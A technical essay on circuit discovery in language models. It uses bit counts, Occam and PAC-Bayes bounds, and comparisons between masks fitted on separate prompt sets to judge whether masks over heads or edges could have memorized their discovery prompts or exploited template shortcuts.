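Whether the edge mask looks too large can depend on the tolerance. Suppose only ten numbers per prompt matter, because the rest of the vocabulary has negligible probability. At a total tolerance of 0.1, each number takes about 3.5 bits, and 200 prompts supply 6,900 bits, more than the mask's 6,414. At 0.4, each number takes just under 2.5 bits, and the total falls to 4,900, less than the mask's. Both totals are probably too high, because the ten numbers are unlikely to vary independently. An average divergence can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found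 that the IOI circuit matched the full network's logit difference well on average but not on many individual prompts.

With the full network as the baseline, these same targets supply no bits, because a receiver who has the frozen network can run it on the prompts and read off every target. A mask fitted to them therefore can't add any information about the task that isn't already in the network. The mask can still memorize the targets, because dropping units destroys most of the network's predictions, and the choice of which units to keep could encode those predictions again, prompt by prompt. A count meant to measure how much the mask could memorize should therefore assume a receiver who can't run the full network.

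### Templates and the first-name shortcut

A count of n log2 K assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that any regularity in data can be used to compress it, which is a reason to doubt this count. Discovery prompts are usually very regular because researchers generate them from templates. Wang and colleagues, for example, filled 15 sentence patterns with names, places and objects.

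Suppose the answer is the first name in all 200 IOI prompts, as "John" is in a prompt that begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The rule "say the first name" then gets every prompt right. If sender and receiver share a list of eight simple rules, the sender can convey all the labels by naming this rule, so the prompts supply 3 bits instead of 200. If five prompts break the rule, the sender also has to give the number of exceptions and identify them, which brings the total to about 42 bits.

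This may have happened in published work. The example sentence comes from Conmy and colleagues, who ran their IOI search on 50 prompts from that one template. If the other 49 prompts put the names in the same order, the first-name rule fits the whole set.

The shortcut works on any new prompt from the same template, so a mask that uses it hasn't memorized anything. Like the opposite-gender shortcut in the simplified IOI task, this shortcut would fail only on a different kind of prompt, in this case one where the answer comes second.

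GPT-2 Small contains position signals that such a mask could use. Wang and colleagues studied a group of heads that steer the output away from the repeated name by passing on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. When they scrambled the name signal but kept the position signal, the average logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they reversed the position signal but kept the name signal, it fell to −0.99, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit on average. If all the prompts have the names in the same order, the position signal never changes, so a mask could replace it with anything that always points to the first name.

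Wang and colleagues used both orders, which removes the shortcut. If the answer comes first in half the prompts and second in the rest, "say the first name" is right only half the time, and the count goes back to 200. The order of items can matter in other tasks too. Rai and colleagues report that one circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question moved from the first item in a list to the eighth.

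The list should contain only rules that the experimenter would reject as an explanation of the behaviour. The rule "say the name that appears only once" fits both orders and would also take 3 bits, but it is the behaviour itself, so it doesn't belong on the list. If the list included rules like it, the labels of every well-defined task would shrink to a few bits, and the count would no longer distinguish a varied set of prompts from a repetitive one.

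### Estimating the reduced count

The simplest estimate follows the example above. Before looking at the mask, the analyst lists possible shortcuts, such as always choosing the first name, the more common name or the name nearest the end of the prompt. For each shortcut, the analyst adds the bits needed to name it to the bits needed to list its exceptions, then takes the lowest total as the count. If no shortcut lowers the count, it stays at n·H(y).

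In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measure how much a given piece of information helps compress a dataset's labels. They shuffle the examples and send the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver both train a model on the labels sent so far and use it to encode and decode the next block. In one test, with questions such as whether a picture contains more cubes than spheres, the labels took fewer bits when the model also received the number of each shape.

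For discovery prompts, the classifier should use only surface features, such as the template, sentence length and how common each name is, to predict whether the answer is the first or second name. The gap between its codelength and n·H(y) measures how much of the label information those features explain. Perez and colleagues send the first 64 labels with no model, which would use up 64 of the 200 bits before the classifier could help, so starting with a block of 8 would be better for small sets. The result also depends on the shuffle, so Perez and colleagues average over five random seeds.

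Counting distinct cases requires no training. Two prompts belong to the same case if some surface feature guarantees that they have the same answer, and each case supplies its bits only once. The nonsensical pronoun task has ten names, so it supplied at most 10 bits, no matter how many prompts the optimizer used.

In Greater-Than, only the last two digits of the start year affect which answers are correct. Bhaskar and colleagues train on 150 prompts, which would supply about 210 bits at 1.4 bits each. If the 99 possible two-digit endings are equally common, the 150 prompts contain only about 77 different ones, and the total falls to around 110 bits.

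The same method can count templates by treating each one as a case, but the count depends on what makes two templates different. The IOI patterns of Wang and colleagues combine 15 wordings with two orders, giving 30 combinations. If the two orders are equally common within each wording, the 200 prompts still supply 200 bits. Counting each combination as a separate template would give at most 30 bits, since each combination fixes whether the answer is the first or second name. But the two orders of one wording differ only in which name is repeated. A shortcut based on the wording alone can't tell them apart, and one that uses the repeated name is already doing the task.

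## Comparing the two counts

In the toy example, 16 masks could produce at most 16 of the 1,024 possible answer lists for ten prompts. The same argument works for any number of masks and prompts, and it tests whether a mask could have memorized its answers.

### Counting answer lists

On n prompts with K possible answers each, the network produces one list of n answers per mask, so M masks produce at most M different lists, whatever the network's weights are. There are K^n possible lists, so the masks can fit at most a fraction M/K^n of them exactly. If the answers were chosen uniformly at random, the chance that at least one mask fits them all would be at most M/K^n.

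A mask family can fit at most a fraction 2^(mask bits − label bits) of all labellings. For the head mask and 200 two-choice prompts, this is 2^(94.6 − 200), or about 2^−105 (2 in 10^32). If the optimizer also chose k from the prompts, the 7 extra bits raise the bound to about 2^−98, which makes no practical difference. For the edge mask, the formula gives 2^6,214, which is uninformative because no fraction exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only with more than about 6,400 prompts. Each further prompt halves it, so ten more bring it down to about one in a thousand.

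The bound applies to random answers, which the head masks would almost certainly have failed to fit. The real answers aren't random. If a mask fits them, something in the frozen network must connect these prompts to these answers, and the mask made use of it. That could be the mechanism for indirect object identification or the first-name shortcut.

The bound covers only the mask, but a trained output layer can memorize many labels by itself. One example is the perceptron, a single-layer classifier that adds up weighted inputs and answers according to the sign of the total. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) starts from the classical result that a large perceptron with trainable weights on M inputs can fit random binary labels for almost 2M examples. A perceptron with 100 inputs can therefore fit nearly 200 random labels, and choosing the best 100 inputs from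 a larger pool raises the limit further.

The label bits also have to be counted correctly. There are about 2^90 ways to arrange the earlier split of 180 "he" and 20 "she" answers, which is fewer than the 2^94.6 head masks, so the mask that passed easily on balanced answers no longer passes. The nonsensical pronoun task has at most 10 label bits, so any family of more than 1,024 masks might contain a mask for each possible assignment of labels.

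### Masks that make mistakes

Few masks get every discovery prompt right. If a mask may be wrong on a share e of the n prompts, it matches its own answer list and every list that differs from that one in at most n·e places. With two possible answers and e below one half, there are at most 2^(n·H(e)) of these lists. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, proves this bound for lists with exactly n·e differences, using the fact that no term of a binomial distribution can exceed 1. The same argument bounds the total number of lists with n·e or fewer differences.

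M masks therefore reach at most M × 2^(n·H(e)) of the 2^n labellings. Memorizing arbitrary labels stays implausible only while

mask bits + n·H(e) < n

At 10% error, H(e) is 0.469, and the head mask on 200 prompts takes 94.6 + 93.8, or about 188 bits. The mask passes because this is below 200, but the bound on the fraction rises from 2^−105 to about 1 in 3,000. At 15% error, the total is 94.6 + 122, or about 217 bits, so the mask fails. Counting the lists exactly lowers both totals by about 3 bits, which doesn't change either result.

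The limit for this mask is just under 12% error. That is stricter than the roughly 26% error expected from a mask that used 95 bits to store 95 answers and guessed the other 105, because a family of masks doesn't have to store answers one by one. If its 2^94.6 answer lists were spread evenly among all the possible ones, almost any labelling would differ from one of them on at most about 12% of the answers.

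The number of prompts needed to pass grows quickly with the error rate:

| Errors on discovery prompts | Prompts needed, 26 of 144 heads | Prompts needed, 1,000 of 32,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 6,400 |
| 5% | 133 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 179 | 12,100 |
| 15% | 243 | 16,400 |
| 20% | 341 | 23,100 |

These are break-even points, and a convincing result needs a margin of about ten bits. With K > 2 possible answers, each mistake can be any of K − 1 wrong answers, which adds n·e·log2(K − 1) bits to the left side of the inequality, and the right side becomes n log2 K.

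Passing doesn't rule out partial memorization. A mask could implement a rule that is right on 180 of 200 prompts and store the 20 exceptions. Storing the exceptions takes about 90 bits, and the head mask has 94.6 bits, so only a few bits would be left for choosing the rule.

### Why enough bits may not be enough

A mask with fewer bits than the labels cannot have memorized them all, but having enough bits doesn't show that it could, because the frozen weights may be unable to produce most of the possible answer lists under any mask. The edge mask has 32 times as many bits as the labels of 200 prompts, and this alone is no evidence that it stored any of them.

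A large family can still produce few lists. The textbook's example is the set of straight lines through the origin of a plane, each labeling the points on one side "yes" and those on the other "no". There are infinitely many such lines, but they can label three points in at most six of the eight possible ways.

*Learning by dilution in a Neural Network* gives the exact storage limit for a simple relative of a learned mask, a perceptron with random, fixed weights that can learn only by removing some of them. With N weights, it can store at most about 0.59N random yes-or-no answers, and it does best when about 32% of the weights remain. Specifying a mask of that density takes N·H(0.32), or about 0.90N, bits. Even at its best, then, the perceptron stores only about 0.65 answers per bit of mask.

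Other families come closer to their limit. If every weight can take one of two values, the count allows 1 bit per weight, and *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007) cites studies that found a capacity of about 0.83 bits per weight. Those studies tried every combination of weights, which is possible only for small networks. On larger networks, an algorithm called belief propagation reached more than 0.7 bits per weight. So a family may contain a mask that memorizes the labels even if the optimizer doesn't find it.

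None of these figures applies directly to a transformer, whose heads and edges often have overlapping functions. A transformer's masks could store much less than 65% of their bits.

Experimental measurements of storage also depend on how well the optimizer works. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how many bits of random text can be stored in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen language model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest reading was 2.00 bits per parameter, and it came from the largest dataset, so the true capacity may be higher. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero after 16,000 training steps, because the adapter had learned the general statistics of the random text but no single sequence well enough to count. More training might have produced a reading above zero. Similarly, a mask that fails to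 fit random labels in a control run might fit them with more training.

### A bound on errors with new prompts

The counting bound concerns only the discovery prompts, but the same count limits how badly a mask can do on new prompts. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that if hypotheses take too many bits to specify, some will fit the data by chance.

The proof has two steps. First take a single mask, chosen before anyone sees the prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, says that its error rate on n prompts falls more than ε below its true error rate with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With M masks, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting M·e^(−2nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, a special case of the Occam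 bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every mask in the family satisfies

true error − discovery error ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Since this holds for every mask at once, it also holds for the one the optimizer picked. ln M is the number of mask bits times 0.693. With δ = 0.05, the largest possible gaps, in percentage points, are:

| Prompts | 26 of 144 heads | 1,000 of 32,000 edges | One mask tested on held-out prompts |
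|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41 | no limit | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 47 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 15 | 0.4 |

For the edge mask, the formula gives 333 points at 200 prompts, which sets no limit. At 10,000 prompts, a perfect fit guarantees slightly better accuracy than guessing between two answers.

The bound is loose when the mask makes few mistakes. A mask with true error rate p gets n independent prompts all right with probability (1 − p)^n, so for a perfect fit one can set M(1 − p)^n equal to δ and solve for p. This lowers the limit on the head mask's true error from 41% to 29% with 200 prompts, and the limit on the edge mask's from 15% to 4.4% with 100,000. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives a version that covers any error rate and cites a proof that nobody can tighten it without further information. If the head mask, which barely passed the counting test,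 gets 10% of 200 prompts wrong, that version limits its true error to 48%, which is barely better than guessing.

The two tests are closely related. For a perfect fit with two possible answers, the limit on true error drops below 50% once the number of prompts n exceeds the mask bits plus log2(1/δ), which is 4.3 bits here. For the edge mask, this happens at 6,418 prompts, almost exactly the number at which the counting bound becomes informative.

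A prior over masks tightens the limit for the masks it favors. The full Occam bound replaces ln M with ln(1/π), where π is the prior probability of the chosen mask. The textbook explains that the analyst may divide δ, the total allowed probability of error, unevenly, provided the shares are fixed before anyone sees the sample. With the shortlist of 40 heads, the mask takes 53 bits instead of 95, so its limit at 200 prompts would fall from 41 points to 32. PAC-Bayes bounds also replace the single mask with a distribution over masks. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) derives them from the finite-class bound.

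All these bounds assume that the discovery prompts are drawn independently from one source and that the new prompts come from the same source. The textbook's example of violating this assumption is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. The prompts used to find a mask usually come from a prompt generator, and the guarantee then covers only other prompts from that generator.

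### Why not just use held-out prompts?

The last column of the table suggests an objection to counting masks, since we can find out whether a mask works on new prompts by testing it on some. Testing is simpler and gives a much tighter bound on the error, because the mask was fixed before the held-out prompts were used and ln M drops out of the formula. If the edge mask gets all 200 held-out prompts right, its true error is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. Counting its bits gives no limit on the error at that sample size.

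The objection is correct whenever fresh prompts of the same kind are available, and template generators can produce thousands of them. The count is still useful in three situations where fresh prompts are unavailable or insufficient.

Counting bits can give a tighter limit on error than held-out prompts when prompts are scarce. Suppose only 60 two-choice prompts exist and a mask that keeps 3 of 144 heads fits them all. Naming the mask takes 19 bits, and the perfect-fit bound limits its true error to 24%. If the experimenter had instead set aside 10 of the 60 prompts and the mask had got all 10 right, the limit would have been 26%. With 30 set aside and all 30 right, it would have been 10%. For someone designing an experiment, then, the count gives a tighter limit only when almost no prompts can be spared. It is more useful for judging a published circuit whose discoverers held out no prompts,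 since it needs only N, k, n and the error rate.

Reusing the held-out set is a second problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a held-out set gives a valid estimate only while the predictor is independent of it. Tuning settings on the held-out score ends that independence. The paper also shows that if everything the analyst has learned from the held-out set fits in b bits, it can take at most 2^b values, so the chance of a misleading result grows by at most a factor of 2^b.

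An exact score on 200 prompts can take 201 values, so it carries up to 7.7 bits. An experimenter who sees ten such scores and adjusts the search after each one may have learned as many as 77 bits about the held-out set, not far short of the 95 bits in the head mask. The guaranteed gap on those 200 prompts then grows from 8.7 points to 37. If the experimenter saw only "pass" or "fail" each time, ten rounds would reveal at most 10 bits, and the gap would be 16 points. Dwork and colleagues build methods for reusing a held-out set that reveal as little about it as possible.

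These are worst cases, and actual damage is often smaller. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, cite a study of a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of overfitting to reused test sets. They also show that counting bits can give a useful limit on a model's true error. They count the bits an expert would need to reproduce the model, if the expert knew the field only up to the day the test set was created. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, 426 bits were enough when they treated an earlier network as known. With 50,000 test images, that limits its true error to 7.4%, compared with a measured error of 4.5%.

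A mask also has a short description of this kind, because the expert can rerun the search from a written recipe and the discovery prompts. This makes the count small when measuring how far the mask has overfitted a reused held-out set. The short description doesn't help when measuring overfitting to the discovery prompts, because the recipe has to include their answers.

Shared templates are the hardest case, because held-out prompts may repeat what the discovery prompts contained. In an example from the textbook, a classifier memorizes whether each student's birthday falls on an even or odd day, for half the students at a university. It can only guess for the rest, but it is right 75% of the time on students drawn at random from the whole university, because it has already memorized the answer for half of them.

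The same can happen with prompts. The 150 Greater-Than prompts, for example, cover only about 77 of the 99 start years. A mask that stored the acceptable answers for every year it had seen, and guessed for the rest, would be right on about 89% of new prompts from the generator. In the pronoun task with ten names, a similar mask could be right on every new prompt. A random held-out split would not detect this memorization. Comparing the mask bits with the number of distinct cases would show that memorization was possible, and holding out whole years or names would then test for it.

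Even without any repeats, a held-out test covers only the kind of prompt it contains. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each of two tasks, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested both circuits on held-out prompts from both tasks. Neither circuit was faithful to the other task, while a circuit found on an equal mixture was faithful to both. Circuits can also differ between wordings of a single task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small by importance for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement, and took the top-ranked edges as that prompt's circuit. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. A held-out set drawn from one group would therefore be weak evidence about prompts in the other. Counting bits has the same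 limitation, because the Occam bound also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the data.

### Passing without finding a mechanism

A mask can pass both tests and still compute something the full network never computes. The count includes no bits for the frozen network itself, only the bits needed to specify which parts to keep, however much those parts can do when combined. Kumar and colleagues, who study pruning, add the number of remaining weights to the information in the mask, but in their setting the weights are also learned from the data.

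Suppose a layer has 1,024 neurons, and keeping only three of them gives the right answer on all 200 two-choice prompts. Naming the three takes about 27 bits. The chance that some set of three would match random answers to all 200 prompts is at most about 2^−173, and the perfect-fit bound limits the true error to about 10%. The sum of these three neurons is therefore a rule that works on new prompts. But in the full network, the other 1,021 neurons also contribute and may cancel or outweigh this sum. The opposite-gender circuits in the simplified IOI task used a rule of this kind.

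A mask can assemble a working classifier from untrained weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes a mask that keeps only the weights that training made large without changing their sign. When applied to the network's original random weights, the mask gave 80% test accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where guessing would give about 10%, and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Information from training could reach the masked network only through the mask's zeros and ones. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports a mask on random weights that matches a trained dense network, and *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses one fixed random network for many tasks, with a separate mask for each. None of these masks can have located a learned mechanism, because a random network doesn't contain one.

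Those masks are long because they choose among single weights. A mask over attention heads has far fewer options, which makes assembly harder, but a short mask isn't necessarily a simple or faithful explanation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that bounds of this type depend on the number of hypotheses, and would be just as favorable to a short list of very complicated ones. The length of a 95-bit mask reflects only how many masks were possible.

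Coarse units also reveal less about how a network does a task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the question-answering benchmark ARC, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. So the masks that pass the bit count most easily may be the least informative about the algorithm the network uses.

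Fine-tuning, where training changes a model's weights, raises the same difficulty. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes between eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one, and notes that accuracy, loss curves and description length don't cleanly separate the two. The corresponding question for a mask is whether it isolates a mechanism already in the network or assembles a new one, and answering it takes experiments on the full network.

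### A decision table

The table compares the mask bits plus n·H(e) with the label bits. When prompts share templates or cases, the label bits should be the reduced count, and n should be the number of distinct cases. "Fresh prompts" are prompts that weren't used to make any choice and don't repeat the discovery cases.

| Bits needed to fit the labels | Accuracy on fresh prompts | What follows | What to do next |
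|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 below the label bits | High | The mask follows a rule that works on this kind of prompt | Try other templates, then test whether the full network uses the same rule |
| At least 10 below the label bits | Near chance | Wholesale memorization is implausible; the fresh prompts probably differ in kind | Look for a shortcut that works only on the discovery prompts |
| At least 10 below the label bits | No fresh prompts | Wholesale memorization is implausible | Use the Occam bound as a limit on the error |
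| Close to or above the label bits | High | The mask had room to memorize, but stored answers can't explain its success | Treat it like a mask that passed the count |
| Close to or above the label bits | Near chance | The mask may have memorized, or found a shortcut that fails on the fresh prompts | Run the search on random labels, and repeat it with more prompts or coarser units |
| Close to or above the label bits | No fresh prompts | The count can't decide | Estimate how much the mask learned, and run the search on random labels |

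## Estimating how much a mask learned from its prompts

The edge mask has room for 6,414 bits, but fitting its prompts may have taken far fewer. Mutual information measures how much a mask depends on the data behind it. To define it, imagine repeating the whole search many times, with new prompts from the same source and a new random seed each time. The masks will vary, and their entropy, H(mask), measures how much. Some of this variation comes from the seed and would remain even if the prompts never changed. That part is H(mask | data), the average entropy of the mask for someone who already knows the data. The rest comes from the prompts:

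I(mask; data) = H(mask) − H(mask | data)

Suppose the search returns each of four masks equally often, and any one set of prompts narrows the choice to two, with the seed determining which one is returned. The mask then has 2 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit comes from the seed, so the mutual information between the mask and the prompts is 1 bit.

Entropy can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most H(mask), which is at most log2 C(N,k). Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can't exceed the entropy of the data. This second limit depends on what varies between repetitions. If the experimenter keeps the same 200 prompts and assigns two-way answers by coin flip, only the answers vary, and the mask can hold at most 200 bits about them. If the experimenter draws new IOI prompts each time, the task determines the answers, and the mutual information measures how much information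 the mask carries about which prompts were drawn. A set of prompts can have thousands of bits of entropy, so the second limit rarely helps in this case.

If a search found the same mechanism in the same units for every new set of prompts, it would return the same mask each time, and the mutual information between the mask and the prompts would be zero. A mask that stored the answers to its own prompts would have to change when the prompts changed. Low mutual information is therefore evidence against memorization, unless every set of prompts contains the same cases, as in the pronoun task with ten names. High mutual information is weaker evidence for memorization, because the prompts may only have affected which of several interchangeable edges the search chose.

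*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) uses a theorem that bounds the gap between training and test performance by the mutual information between the training data and the learned parameters. For error rates, the average gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information in natural-log units (bits times 0.693). This resembles the Occam bound but applies to the average over many searches, not to any single mask. If the edge mask had learned only 20 bits from 200 prompts, the average gap would be at most 19 percentage points. At the full 6,414 bits, the formula gives more than 100 percentage points, so it sets no limit.

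### Effective parameter count

Kumar and colleagues use mutual information to explain a puzzle about pruning. Sparse networks that train as well as the full network do exist, but researchers have had little success finding them without training the full network first. Kumar and colleagues argue that a mask found through training contains information about the data, so the sparse network is larger than it looks. They measure its size by an effective parameter count:

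I(mask; data) + average of log2 W

Here W is the number of weight settings still available after the mask is chosen. The sum follows from splitting what the network learned into the information in the mask and the information the weights add, which is at most log2 W bits. Real-valued weights are rounded to a fine grid, so the second term becomes the number of kept weights times a logarithmic factor.

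Their theorem applies when the labels contain noise of variance σ² that no function of the input can predict, and the inputs come from a suitably spread-out high-dimensional distribution. If a network's mean squared error on n training examples is below σ² by some margin ε, the network must have fitted part of the noise. With high probability, its output must then have a slope of at least about ε√(nd/p) somewhere, where d is the input dimension and p is the effective parameter count. A network that fits noise while keeping its slopes small therefore needs a large p, and if it keeps few weights, most of p has to come from the mask.

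Kumar and colleagues do not apply their formula to circuits in a pretrained network, but it suggests that only the mask term remains there. Each mask on a frozen network has only one possible weight setting, so W is 1 and log2 W is 0. This inference treats the frozen weights as given, just as Kumar and colleagues treat a network's random starting weights. The theorem doesn't apply to a task like IOI, where every prompt has one right answer and there is no label noise to fit.

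To show how large the mask term could be, they assume it reaches its maximum, log2 C(N,k). At 5% density that is 5.7 bits per kept weight, and this figure grows as the mask gets sparser, with or without the misprint in their formula. They did not measure how much a mask actually holds.

The mutual information between the mask and the data has to be counted however the mask is found. Kumar and colleagues consider a brute-force search that tests every subnetwork on the data and keeps the best, without training any weights. This search also creates high mutual information, because the data determine which subnetwork it keeps.

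They also give an example of a frozen network in which a mask memorizes random labels. The network has one hidden layer with random weights and exponentially many neurons, so for each training input there is almost certainly a neuron closely aligned with it. A bias of −0.8 keeps each of these neurons inactive on every other training input. The mask keeps only one such neuron per input. Each label is only one bit, but the mask's information about the data per example is proportional to d, because choosing the mask requires finding a neuron that matches the whole input. The example proves that frozen weights don't prevent memorization, but no real transformer has a layer nearly that wide.

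In one experiment, they gave small networks 30 random points with random yes-or-no labels and measured the share each pruned network could memorize, averaging over 250 networks and datasets. With the same number of kept weights, networks memorized more points using masks from iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains the network and removes its smallest weights, than using masks chosen before training. They found the same pattern on noisy versions of two image datasets. They attribute the gap to information in the mask, but the kept weights in these experiments were also trained on the data, so some masks may have left weights that were easier to train.

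A second experiment tracked how closely a network's output correlated with the noise in 1,000 training labels. The correlation rose during training and fell after each round of pruning. Adding enough noise to the gradients eliminated it. This is consistent with gradients carrying information from the data into the network, although the correlation measures the whole network, not just the mask.

Kumar and colleagues computed the mutual information directly only for networks with 21 parameters, trained on six examples. Their pruning methods are deterministic once the starting weights are fixed, so H(mask | data) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the masks. They estimated this entropy from 32,000 random datasets and found more information in masks made after training than in masks made before. They doubt that the result is representative, because whole layers of these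 tiny networks disappear at high sparsity. The method also couldn't work for a real circuit, because an entropy estimated by counting how often each mask appears in R runs can't exceed log2 R bits. That limit is about 15 bits for 32,000 runs, and detecting 200 bits would take at least 2^200 runs.

### Random masks and PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid that problem by comparing two distributions over masks, both written down explicitly. A random mask keeps unit i with probability q_i, independently of the others, and its error is the average over masks drawn this way. The prior is another set of probabilities, p_i, which must not depend on the prompts used to test the mask. The KL divergence between the two is the sum over units of

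q_i log2(q_i/p_i) + (1 − q_i) log2((1 − q_i)/(1 − p_i))

With a prior that keeps each edge with probability 1/32, a definite mask with 1,000 edges comes to 6,420 bits, as before. An edge kept half the time adds only 1.5 bits, compared with 5 for one that is always kept. Leaving a choice open therefore takes fewer bits, and it doesn't hurt the fit if both options work equally well. Averaged over possible datasets, the divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information between the mask and the data, whatever the prior.

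A prior fitted on some of the prompts can be much closer to the final distribution. Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, split the training data in two. They fit the prior on the first part, adjust the final distribution using all the data, and evaluate the bound on the m examples that the prior never used. With

ε = (KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

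and KL in natural-log units, the true error of a random mask with no errors on those m examples is at most 2ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 prompts are used to learn the prior, and the final distribution's divergence from it is 100 bits. With δ = 0.05, a perfect fit on the other 1,000 prompts limits the true error to 15%. If the prior had used no prompts and the divergence were 6,420 bits, even a perfect fit on all 2,000 prompts would not limit the error. Using more prompts for the prior usually reduces the divergence, but it also reduces m, the number of prompts left for the bound.

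In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, the final random network had 10% lower test error than the prior when the prior used 40% of the data and 97.5% of the weights were pruned. The guaranteed limit on the final network's error was also below the prior's test error, so no held-out test of the prior could have given a better guarantee. However, Hayou and colleagues adjusted only the weights in the last stage of these runs, leaving the keep probabilities unchanged. The masks therefore added nothing to the divergence, and a network with frozen weights could not have improved this way. When they trained the probabilities in an experiment on MNIST, the values spread out between 0 and 1 while the prior was being fitted and barely moved afterwards, which they attributed to the divergence penalty. So a small divergence may mean that the remaining data had little to add, or that the penalty stopped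 the mask from using that data.

### Fitting masks on two sets of prompts

A simpler estimate needs only two ordinary masks, fitted on disjoint sets of prompts. The first mask doesn't depend on the second set, so a receiver who already has the first mask can use it to decode the second mask. The sender only has to specify which edges to remove from the first mask and which to add.

If two 1,000-edge masks share 900 edges, there are C(1000,100) ways to choose the edges to remove from the first mask and C(31000,100) ways to choose their replacements. Specifying these choices takes 464 + 967, or about 1,430 bits, compared with about 6,400 for describing the second mask from scratch. Specifying the number of shared edges takes another 10 bits. The table shows how the total changes with the overlap (edges in both masks divided by edges in either).

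| Edges in both masks | Overlap | Bits to describe the second mask |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.98 | 205 |
| 900 | 0.82 | 1,430 |
| 750 | 0.60 | 2,900 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 4,680 |
| 31 (as expected by chance) | 0.02 | 6,410 |

A code built without the second set of prompts has an average length of at least H(mask), which is at least as large as the mutual information, so the estimate tends to be too high. For the edge mask, the estimate would fall to the 200 label bits only if the two masks shared about 990 of their 1,000 edges.

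The same calculation can tighten the Occam bound, because the first mask is a valid prior for the second. If two 26-head masks share 24 heads, describing the second given the first takes about 26 bits instead of 95, counting the bits needed to specify how many heads they share. If the second mask perfectly fits its own set of 200 prompts, the bound on its true error is then 10% instead of 29%.

The two sets should share no cases, because two masks that had memorized the same ten names in the pronoun task could agree completely. But the sets should contain the same mix of templates. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between circuits from their two groups of templates, so splitting the cases by template group would mostly measure differences in wording.

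Both sets also need to be as large as the one the experimenter intends to use. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports 20 repeated searches per image class in vision transformers, each using 8 to 128 images, and the overlap between circuits rose steadily with the number of images. Halving a small prompt set could make the masks look less stable than they would be on the full set, so it is better to generate a second full-sized set.

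### Removing the seed noise

Two searches can return different masks even on the same prompts. Those differences add to the description of the second mask but contain no information about the data, and for learned masks they could make up most of the total. At an overlap of 0.6, typical of Bhaskar and colleagues' repeated runs, a two-set estimate would be about 2,900 bits even if the prompts had no effect on which mask the search returned.

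One correction is to fit two masks on the same prompts with different seeds and subtract the bits needed to describe one mask given the other. If the two masks share 920 edges, that description takes about 1,200 bits, and subtracting it from 1,430 leaves about 235 bits attributed to the prompts. This estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, and each extra shared edge changes it by about 12 bits, so it needs to be averaged over many pairs.

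Using the same seed for both sets doesn't solve the problem, because a slight change in the prompts can lead the optimizer to a different but equally good mask. With a fixed seed, all of that difference counts as information about the prompts.

Comparing frequencies works better. The experimenter fits, say, 20 masks on each set of prompts with different seeds, records how often each edge is kept, and computes the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies (after moving any 0 or 1 slightly inward). An edge kept in 60% of runs on one set and 50% on the other adds 0.03 bits, whereas describing its state in a single mask would take about 1 bit. With 20 runs per set, noise in the frequencies still adds about 0.07 bits per undecided edge, or 72 bits for 1,000 of them. The calculation also treats edges as independent, so it can miss information in how they combine. For example, if masks fitted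 on one set always keep both or neither of two edges, and masks fitted on the other always keep exactly one, each edge may have a frequency of 50% in both sets, and the calculation would show no difference.

### Measured stability across prompts

Most stability measurements come from attribution rankings, which usually involve no random seed, so any difference between two circuits comes from the prompts. Most use edge attribution patching (EAP) or EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients along a path between two prompts.

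Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used this family of methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 resamples of each prompt set, with replacement, and repeated the search on each. The average overlap between the circuits found was 0.56 across models and tasks, compared with 0.79 when they generated new prompt sets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The lower overlap for resamples is surprising, because two resamples share many prompts. One possible reason is that a resample repeats some prompts and omits others, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original set.

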